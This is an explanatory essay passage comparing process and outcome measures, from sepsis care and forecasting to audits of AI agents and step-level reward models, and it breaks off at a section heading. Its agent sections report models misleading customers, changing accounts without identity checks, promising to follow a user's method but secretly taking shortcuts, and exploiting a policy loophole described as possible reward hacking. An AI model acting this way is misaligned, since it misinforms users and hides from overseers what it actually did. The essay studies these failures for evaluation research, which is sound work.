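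*Compliance with the 2021 surviving sepsis campaign Hour-1 Bundle* (Mahoro, Mvukiyehe and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Rwanda that trained its staff to try to raise compliance. Before the training, 14% of 78 patients received at least four of the bundle's five steps. Afterwards, 76% of 82 patients did, and deaths fell from 74.4% to 51.2%. However, the later patients were less severely ill, with a median SOFA score of 5, compared with 11 before the training. The staff may have learned to recognise milder cases, or the hospital may have admitted different patients.

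Mahoro and colleagues did adjust for a simpler severity score based on vital signs, and patients with compliant care still had much lower odds of death (an odds ratio of 0.18). In the same analysis, the odds ratio for death was 19 for patients who received two litres of fluid or more in the first hour. Two litres is about what the protocol prescribes for a 67 kg patient with low blood pressure. Fluid can harm patients in hospitals that can't treat its complications, but an effect that large is hard to believe. Doctors probably gave the most fluid to the patients who were closest to death. If the adjustment didn't account for that, it may also not have accounted for many of the differences between compliant and non-compliant cases.

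### Deaths before and after SEP-1 began

Researchers can avoid comparing easy patients with hard ones by comparing outcomes for all patients before and after a policy starts. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, using data on 117,510 patients at 114 American hospitals from late 2013 to the end of 2017. When hospitals start looking harder for sepsis, they find milder cases, so their death rates fall even if care is no better. The researchers therefore selected patients by fixed criteria, such as blood pressure and blood-test results, rather than by the hospitals' own diagnoses.

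Lactate testing rose from 61.9% of patients before SEP-1 to 77.9% after it. The share of patients who died in hospital or were discharged to hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. Adjusting for severity of illness did not reveal a change in this rate, either when the policy began or in the trend afterwards.

Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospices rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. The researchers combined the two figures because a measure that counts only deaths in hospital can improve when more patients die elsewhere.

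The study tests whether introducing the SEP-1 requirement saved lives, not whether the steps themselves do. It had no comparison group of hospitals without SEP-1, and its data did not record how much fluid patients received. The estimate for an immediate change was also imprecise (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.70 to 1.29). But several other research groups have made similar before-and-after comparisons, and according to the 2025 study, these together indicate that hospitals did more of what SEP-1 requires but deaths did not fall as a result.

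### Do hospitals with better process scores have fewer deaths?

A patient choosing a hospital, or an insurer paying one, needs to know whether hospitals with the best process scores also have the best results. In *Hospital quality measures*, Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017) compared five process indicators with death rates in French hospitals in 2009. Each indicator covered between 304 and 1,068 hospitals. To allow for differences between patients, they divided each hospital's deaths by the number expected for patients like its own.

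Only two of the five indicators were linked to deaths. Hospitals that kept more complete anaesthetic records had fewer deaths within 30 days, though not within 60 or 90. Hospitals that weighed more of their patients within two days of admission had fewer deaths over all three periods. In the model, a hospital that weighed everyone would have about half as many deaths within 90 days as one that weighed nobody.

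Weighing patients helps staff notice malnutrition, but it is unlikely to prevent half of all deaths. A more plausible explanation for the link is that hospitals that remember to weigh patients are careful in other ways too. If so, the indicator is useful as evidence of good care but would be a poor target, because a badly run hospital could weigh more patients without improving anything else. Prescribing four recommended drugs after a heart attack showed no clear link with deaths, but the estimate was so imprecise that it is weak evidence about the drugs either way.

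Ngantcha and colleagues also cite a 2007 review of 51 relationships between process indicators and adjusted death rates. Better process scores were associated with lower death rates in 51% of them and higher death rates in 18%. The remaining 31% showed no association.

The Dutch study by Salampessy and colleagues found few links between indicators, and many of those were in the wrong direction. The researchers also tested whether random variation from year to year was hiding other links. When they averaged each hospital's scores over several years, 10 of 38 comparisons were statistically significant, eight of them in the expected direction. That is about twice the share they found in single years, but most comparisons still showed no detectable link.

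Salampessy and colleagues then looked at changes within the same hospital, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between hospitals, such as one always treating sicker patients. Only 5 of 38 comparisons were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. They concluded that the public should not use such indicators to judge which hospitals get better results, though hospital managers may still find them useful.

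### Randomised trials that broke an accepted link

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so sicker patients don't end up disproportionately in one group. Two famous trials used this design to test treatments that doctors expected to save lives because they improved a proxy for survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. It then randomised only the patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed to receive a drug or placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

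The ACCORD trial tested intensive lowering of blood sugar in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. High blood sugar is associated with more heart disease, and doctors hoped that lowering it to near-normal levels would prevent deaths. The ACCORD Study Group (2008) reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* that the treatment lowered blood sugar. But 257 people in the intensive group died (5.0%), compared with 203 in the standard group (4.0%), and the organisers stopped the intensive treatment early. The trial tested a whole treatment strategy, including large combinations of drugs, so it doesn't show that low blood sugar itself caused the extra deaths.

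Both trials tested intermediate outcomes, a steady heartbeat and normal blood sugar, which seem much more closely tied to survival than a completed checklist. The trials are therefore a warning about any proxy, including outcome measures that don't directly measure what the patient wants. They don't show that following protocols is generally harmful.

Nobody has randomised hospitals or patients to SEP-1 as a whole, but trials have tested some of the ideas behind it. Early sepsis guidelines relied heavily on treating patients until their circulation reached set targets. Nguyen and colleagues write that later trials at many hospitals found that strict targets were no better than the usual care of the time, although the patients in those trials were less ill.

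The most disputed step in SEP-1 is giving the prescribed dose of fluid. In a trial in Africa, patients who received fluid aggressively had worse breathing and more deaths. Two trials in better-equipped hospitals found no difference in deaths between giving more fluid and giving less. Most patients in such trials had received roughly the SEP-1 dose before they were randomised, so the trials don't show whether that first dose helps. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a more recent trial, doctors treating one group gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it. That group received less fluid and needed organ support for a shorter time than the comparison group. A doctor who follows the same approach from the start could fail SEP-1 unless she records an accepted reason for giving less.

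### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

An earlier American measure shows how a deadline can affect diagnosis. In the early 2000s, Medicare and the main hospital accreditor began scoring hospitals on whether pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. The supporting evidence came from patient records. *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 13,771 older patients. Of those treated within four hours, 6.8% died in hospital, compared with 7.4% of those treated later.

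Pneumonia can be hard to distinguish from heart failure or bronchitis in the first few hours. A doctor who waits for more test results risks missing the deadline for antibiotics, and can avoid that risk by giving them to every breathless patient. The measure counted only patients who turned out to have pneumonia, so giving antibiotics to the others did not lower the hospital's score.

*Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003 and 2005, before and after the four-hour rule took hold. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%. The share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%, so doctors' initial diagnoses were wrong more often. The study covered only that hospital, and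 other things may have changed there over the two years. Medicare later extended the deadline to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

Critics of SEP-1 fear the same effect, because its clock also starts before doctors can be sure of the diagnosis. The evidence so far is mixed. In the 2021 study, the share of patients given one group of powerful antibiotics rose from 27.7% at the end of 2013 to 40.4% four years later, but the rise had begun before SEP-1 and did not speed up when the policy started. Some of the other before-and-after studies found an increase linked to the policy.

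Several medical societies now want CMS to judge sepsis care by outcomes adjusted for how ill patients were. CMS has moved a little in this direction. From fiscal year 2030, it will reduce payments to hospitals partly according to how many sepsis patients are readmitted within 30 days. Readmission is an odd outcome to choose for a deadly disease, because patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted.

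### AI tools for SEP-1 compliance

Developers have built AI systems to help hospitals recognise sepsis earlier and complete protocol steps on time. Nguyen and colleagues summarise 12 studies of such tools. Only three of the summaries report deaths. Five mainly report how accurately a model predicts or detects sepsis, and four report measures such as how often staff responded to alerts, how quickly patients received antibiotics, or how many cases met the protocol.

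All three studies found fewer deaths, but none was a randomised trial. In one, patients whose doctors responded to an alert within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality than other patients with alerts. Doctors may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious, and the four-hospital study suggests that patients with obvious sepsis are more likely to survive. Another study examined two emergency departments before and after they introduced a deep-learning system called COMPOSER. Compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. The third study was a quality-improvement project that used simple rules at a community hospital.

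Other systems are optimised directly for survival. The "AI Clinician" used the records of 96,156 patients to learn which doses of fluid and vasopressors seemed to maximise survival. Its developers reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing compliant with non-compliant care, because patients who respond well to ordinary doses may be both easier to treat as recommended and more likely to live. No one has yet tested such a system's advice on fluids in a randomised trial.

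Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) did measure survival in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial of an AI tool for SEP-1 with 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals in San Diego. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed each sepsis patient's chart at discharge and assessed whether the care had met SEP-1. Experts checked its assessments and agreed with 92%. Physicians in the intervention group then received an email that congratulated them or explained what had gone wrong and how to improve their care or notes. The other physicians got feedback only if their case was among the 20 a month that the hospitals sent to CMS, and that feedback usually came three or four months later.

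Compliance was 82.9% in the intervention group and 70.1% in the control group. Most of the gap came from the fluid step, which 1.7% of cases failed in the intervention group and 13.2% failed in the control group. Physicians can pass that step by giving the full dose or by recording a good reason for giving less, such as heart failure. More patients in the intervention group received the full dose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in documentation rather than treatment.

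Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but with 301 patients the trial had little chance of detecting a difference. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 16% to 14%, about the size reported for COMPOSER, would take roughly 5,000 patients in each group by the standard sample-size formula for comparing two groups.

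## Audits of AI agents that check both the steps and the final state

An AI agent leaves a full trace, so an auditor can check both the steps and the final state of the same run, whereas hospital researchers have to reconstruct care from charts. Several research groups did this kind of audit in 2026 and found many runs that reached the right result in the wrong way, although some of the rules the agents broke did not protect anyone.

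### How a benchmark and an audit score the same booking

Two of the audits use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, which simulate customer service. The agent works for a company, such as an airline or a shop, and has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state the task's author expected. Some tasks also check what the agent told the customer.

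Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains why the database matters more than the conversation when judging the outcome of an agent's work. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A correct database can still hide bad service. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give the example of a customer who wants to move a $200 flight from 5 March to 7 March, under a policy that charges $50 for most changes. Someone auditing the trace would ask:

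- Did the agent confirm the customer's identity before opening the booking?
- Did the price and fee it quoted match the records and the policy?
- Did the customer agree before the agent made the change?
- Did the agent's closing message match what it had done?

An agent that moved the flight and charged $50 but told the customer the change was free would pass the database check and fail the audit.

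### Corrupt success

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the expected final state but breaks a rule on the way. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then graded the traces. Six of its checks covered whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions.

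The researchers combined these checks into a stricter success score:

*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅ × *I*₆.

Here *U* is 1 if the run reached the expected state and 0 otherwise, and each *I* is 1 if the run passed that check and 0 otherwise. One failed check therefore reduces the whole score to zero.

| Agent and tasks | Reached the expected state | Also passed all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
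|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral had a higher ordinary score than Kimi but a lower strict score. A shop that chose between them by checking only the final database would have picked Mistral, which misinformed customers more often.

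Under this all-or-nothing rule, an agent that passes each of the six checks 95% of the time, with independent errors, would fail about 26% of its runs, which is roughly GPT-5's rate.

GPT-5 also graded its own traces, which may have improved its results. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed on 124. Their checks focused on violations GPT-5 had reported, so they provide little evidence about any it missed.

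Some of the violations could clearly hurt someone. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her account, which showed regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. That colleague might then have paid her compensation she wasn't owed. The run got full marks because GPT-5 had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

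Kimi rebooked another customer correctly but told him that his 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69. Other violations, such as transferring a customer to a human unnecessarily, were much less serious. The strict score counts all violations equally. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### Rules that protect nobody

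*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that automatically detects when an agent breaks its rules. A language model first extracts checkable rules from the agent's instructions. For the airline agent, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. A language model then checks each trace against the rules.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of Claude's 58 traces with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

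That figure is less alarming given which rule Claude broke most often. AgentPex recorded 723 violations across all of Claude's traces, successful or not, and in 449 of them Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. The researchers report that 128 of 140 Claude traces were affected. If that count refers to this violation, as it seems to, only 12 traces lacked it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect traces had it.

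In one of the perfect runs, a customer with seven reservations wanted to cancel two that clashed with others. Claude cancelled the right two, but violations lowered the run's AgentPex score to 85 out of 100. Claude had combined text with a tool call four times, had not looked up the bookings again after cancelling them, and had told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments.

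The violations that Sharma and colleagues describe differ greatly in the harm they could do:

| Violation | Times recorded | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an account without checking the customer's identity | 7 (o4-mini) | A stranger could change or cancel someone's order |
| Not checking the record after changing it | 30 (Claude) | A failed change could go unnoticed |
| Adding up prices without the calculator tool | 11 (Claude) | The customer could get a wrong total |
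| Making subjective comments | 7 (Claude) | Probably none |
| Writing to the customer and calling a tool in one message | 449 (Claude), 29 (GPT-4.1), 0 (o4-mini) | Probably none |

A developer may have a good reason for the rule about messages, such as company software that can't display text that arrives with a tool call, but a customer would hardly care about it. In the researchers' example of Claude skipping the calculator, Claude correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

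Counting violations equally can therefore reward the wrong target. o4-mini scored 80.6 on AgentPex's measure of following the prescribed workflow, while Claude scored 59.2. Yet o4-mini was the only one of the three models that changed accounts without checking who was asking. A company that chose an agent by the workflow score would have picked the one with the security problem. Sharma and colleagues suggest avoiding o4-mini where authentication is critical.

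AgentPex's scores are somewhat related to results. Its score for rules about the agent's output averaged 70.2 on runs that τ²-bench passed and 56.9 on runs that it failed, with an AUC of 0.680. But the grader had instructions to penalise a violation more heavily if it affected the final state, so some of that relationship came from how it scored violations.

### When the user asks for a particular method

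*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studied instructions from users, whereas the rules in AgentPex came from the agent's developer. In the main example, an auditor tells a model to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts or helper agents. The model agrees, then summarises them all with a single batched call. Shin defines the compliance gap as the difference between how often models promise to follow a method and how often they follow it.

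Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ignored the instruction in all 60 sessions under default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions but never did. When Shin removed the tools for delegating work, compliance rose to 75%, so the models could often use the method. Shin attributes the gap partly to training that rewards what models write without observing what they do.

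If the summaries are accurate, an outcome score will not reveal the shortcut. Whether the shortcut matters depends on why the user asked for the method. Someone who only wants summaries may be glad to get them sooner, but an auditor who must certify that each file was checked individually would be certifying something false. Models also followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but followed instructions to mask personal data only 4% of the time, which could expose private information.

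Nine people who judged compliance from the models' messages alone recognised none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin argues from information theory that no reader could detect the gap from text alone. That seems too strong, since a summary that gets a file's contents wrong can reveal the shortcut. With the tool log, an auditor can count the files the agent opened.

### A loophole that helped the customer

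Final-state scoring can also mark good work as a failure. In one of Cao and colleagues' airline tasks, a woman with a family emergency asks GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy flight, change its date or add insurance. The policy allows none of these, so GPT-5 refuses all three requests, but it offers her a new booking for $186, and she accepts.

The run got full marks only because the simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never had a chance to make the booking. If it had made the booking, the run would have failed because the task's author expected the database to stay unchanged, even though the policy allowed the agent to make new bookings.

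Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a solution the task's author hadn't expected. A distressed customer wanted to postpone his basic economy flight by two days. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the author expected a refusal. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Claude worked out that it could upgrade him first and then move his flight.

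Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The customer would get the flight he wanted but pay more. In its advice on evaluations, Anthropic warns designers against requiring a specific sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid methods that nobody anticipated. It says it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took".

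That advice would not have been enough for this run to pass, because τ²-bench already graded the final state and the task's author had allowed for only one correct final state. Anthropic also tells designers to read traces to find out whether failures are fair, and its sample evaluation for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so it does not recommend ignoring the path altogether.

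The airline could reasonably object to Claude's solution. If it sells basic economy cheaply because passengers can't change their flights, a two-step way around the ban defeats its purpose, even though each step is allowed. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Claude stopped doing it when the policy explicitly stated that the aim was to prevent every route to a change. Anthropic also acknowledges in its launch announcement that, in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

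Claude has the better case under the policy as written, because it broke no stated rule and the airline would have received the extra fare. Cao and colleagues' audit faulted Kimi for not mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades when it told a customer that basic economy bookings can't be changed. An agent could therefore fail the benchmark for using the exception, or fail the audit for not mentioning it. The airline could settle this by stating the purpose of the ban, and a fair test would include that purpose in the agent's instructions.

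Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, describes a re-evaluation in which researchers read traces from τ-bench's airline tasks. They found that published scores had understated the agents' abilities by nearly 50% and missed entire categories of dangerous behaviour. The final-state score can thus be too low for some runs and too high for others, and an average will not reveal either error.

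### Keeping the two scores apart

Some evaluators now report process and outcome separately. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, do this for agents that use websites through screenshots, clicks and typing. Their verifier, a program that judges completed runs, first writes a rubric for the task without seeing what the agent did. The process score is

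*r* = points earned ÷ points available,

counting only criteria that apply to the situation the agent met. The outcome score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

An agent doesn't lose process marks for obstacles outside its control. If it finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a password that the user never supplied, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Adjusting hospital death rates for how ill the patients were serves a similar purpose. The agent still loses process marks for avoidable errors, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

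Rosset and colleagues scored two agents on three sets of web tasks. One agent was Fara-7B, a small model built for using computers, and the other was a system based on GPT-5.

| Tasks | Agent | Passed on process | Passed on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 64.9% | 48.6% |
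| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 63.5% | 39.9% |

The gap between the process and outcome pass rates is the minimum share of runs on which the two scores disagreed. The actual share could be higher, because any run that passed only on outcome would have narrowed the gap. The scores disagreed on at least 8% of runs in the comparison with the smallest gap and at least 24% in the one with the largest. For GPT-5 on WebTailBench, at least 37% of the runs that passed on process failed to give the user what they had asked for.

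Obstacles explain only some of these failures. People can also give too much credit to work that looks methodical. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 runs, then showed them the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 34 of their judgements about the outcome, 31 from success to failure.

One annotator had passed an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent applied the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but overlooked a cheaper one in the results. This is the reverse of outcome bias, since a good method improved the annotator's view of a bad result. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but this one could check the cheaper listing in the screenshots.

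Pairs of annotators also agreed with each other less about process (kappa of 0.45) than about outcome (0.57) before they saw the verifier's reasoning. The verifier agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

Much of the work went into getting the rubrics right. Early versions included requirements the user had never mentioned. For example, when a user asked for a live music event and songs by the artists, the rubric also required ticket information and web links. When the same model call both wrote and scored the rubric, the criteria tended to match whatever the agent had done.

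### Scoring every step

The original OSWorld benchmark tests agents on desktop computers and mostly checks the files they produce at the end, so an agent that fails at the ninth of ten stages scores the same as one that fails at the first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected much more detailed judgements in *OSWorld-Pro* by dividing 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can reach only after completing the earlier ones.

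Annotators marked, for each step of the recorded runs, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Sol to label new runs. In tests, it agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

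A completed subgoal is an intermediate outcome and doesn't show that the agent used a good method. Counting subgoals can still reveal differences that pass rates don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished similar shares of the tasks (74.8% and 75.7%), but Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%. When Opus 5 failed a task, it left about twice as many subgoals undone as Sol did. A user who needs the whole task finished would have little reason to prefer either model, but someone who can take over a partly finished task might prefer Sol.

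The labels on individual steps come closer to measuring how an agent works. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. That run would get a perfect outcome score, although the user would have paid for the wasted steps and waited for them. The labels also show developers what to fix. Only 39% of the clicks by MiniMax M3, a weaker model, made progress, partly because it often missed the button it was trying to press.

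Wang and colleagues compare Opus 5's 75.7% with a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap shows that the new tasks are harder. It doesn't measure how often process and outcome scores disagree.

### Outcome tests that require a particular method

A test that checks only the finished work can still require a particular method. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from a real Python project, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. According to Anthropic, a repair succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

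Suppose someone reports that a website accepts empty passwords. The original programmer's fix displayed the message "Password required", and the test checks for those exact words. An agent that makes the site reject empty passwords with the message "Please enter a password" fixes the bug but fails the test.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the SWE-bench Verified tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI also said that models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. Tests can also accept wrong solutions. Arize cites a study that found that 20% of the solutions credited to the top 30 entries on a SWE-bench leaderboard were wrong.

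Anthropic describes similar faults in other benchmarks. Some Terminal-Bench tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup. The evaluation group METR found tasks that instructed agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it to pass, so agents that followed the instructions lost marks.

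*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, instead grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer can accept a repair that no test author thought of, or reject one that passes every test but would make the program harder to maintain. This standard is closer to what a software project needs from an agent, but it brings back some of the difficulties of judging process, because two competent maintainers may disagree about whether a change should be merged.

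## Experiments that change what is rewarded, in people and in AI models

By changing the reward and comparing the results, experimenters can learn how people or models work under different scores, which an auditor can't learn from grading finished work. These experiments test what happens when the score becomes a target. Most of them only partly answer the separate question of whether the score was good evidence before anyone aimed at it.

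### Forecasters judged on method, accuracy or both

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament. For ten months, the volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or the spread of Ebola to Europe, and they could revise their estimates until each question closed.

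People in the three main groups first took the same 90-minute course, which taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group was accountable only for the accuracy of its forecasts, the process group only for how it made them, and the hybrid group for both equally.

The process score was better founded than most. Half of it came from four activities:

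- how often people updated their forecasts
- how many links they put in their explanations
- how many news stories they opened
- how many explanations they wrote

The researchers chose these because they had predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied what the course taught.

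The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
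|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Neither | 0.41 | – |

On a question with two options, a forecaster who always gave the eventual result a 63% chance would score about 0.27, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.34. The gap between the outcome and process groups is therefore real but modest. It was even smaller for individual forecasters (0.018), and it was not statistically significant on another measure of error.

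The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected the process group to do better at first. They had also expected the outcome group to do better in the long run, because people who are held accountable for their method have little reason to try anything the guidelines don't recommend.

The 0.41 for people accountable for neither is harder to interpret. The researchers recruited that group separately and did not train it, so its members may have been worse forecasters to begin with.

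The process group did better at sharing knowledge. Its explanations led readers to change their forecasts more often. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the forecast more accurate, and the average gain was similar whichever group had written the explanation. A company that wants its analysts to learn from each other might therefore accept slightly worse forecasts. The hybrid group did nearly as well as the best group on both forecast accuracy and knowledge sharing.

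In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most to gain from using them, was the least accurate. Like weighing patients in French hospitals, following the guidelines may indicate careful work but be a poor thing to reward.

The outcome group may have improved partly because it could see its mistakes sooner. It received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group received process scores monthly and a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only at the end of the season. Chang and colleagues also tested only one version of each scheme, so a better process score might have closed the gap.

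### How answers and steps become rewards

AI developers face the same choice when they train a model. They can give feedback on the final result (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school maths problems.

Suppose a baker fills four trays with six rolls each and sells nine rolls. The right answer to how many are left is 15. The two methods would label three possible solutions like this:

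| Solution | Outcome labels for the two steps | Process labels for the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15 | Right, right | Right, right |
| 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 16 | Wrong, wrong | Right, wrong |
| 4 × 6 = 26, then 26 − 9 = 15 | Right, right | Wrong, wrong |

A program can produce the outcome labels by checking the final answer and marking every step right or wrong to match. The process labels need a person, who finds the first serious mistake and marks that step and all later ones as wrong. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 process labels on 1,560 solutions.

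The researchers then trained reward models to predict the labels of new solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer, while a process-supervised (or step-level) reward model estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct.

They used the reward models in two ways. First, a language model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the reward model helped choose among them. This is a form of evaluation, since the language model doesn't change. Second, they trained the language model to imitate the solutions the reward model scored highest. In this training, the outcome-supervised version picked the best of 96 complete solutions, and the process-supervised version picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

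Developers who want one score for a whole solution have to combine the step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with twenty steps at 98% each then scores 0.67, while one with five steps at 95% each scores 0.77, so the shorter solution scores higher although each of its steps is less certain. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid any error, but a developer who trains a model on this score may get one that leaves out useful steps.

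### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people found a mistake in the working. The table shows some of their results.

| How the model learned | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
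| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

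The first two models gave almost the same number of right answers, but the one trained only on answers made mistakes in the working for nearly twice as many of them. An evaluator who checked only answers would have rated the two about equally, which would be fine for someone who just needs the number but not for a pupil trying to learn from the working.

Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised reward model's predictions agreed more closely with people's labels of which steps were correct than with the answer labels it had learned from. The answers to these problems are whole numbers, and a wrong step rarely leads to the right one, so recognising sound working is probably the easiest way to predict a right answer. This might not hold for yes-or-no questions, where a bad argument often reaches the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the effect may be specific to their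 dataset.

The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. People checked 200 right answers from each model, so the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is about one solution. The raters also disagreed a lot: the 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if we counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and rise to 22.8% if we counted mistakes that either rater saw.

When the researchers let their system decline to answer 30% of the questions, its rate of wrong answers fell to 2.7%. A score can therefore help a user decide which answers to trust, even if nobody uses the score for training.

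In 2023, Lightman and colleagues also used a step-level reward model to choose among solutions to harder mathematics problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that step labels make reward models more reliable than answer labels do. Lightman's study tested how well reward models grade solutions, and a model that grades well may still fail when another model trains against it.

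### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards

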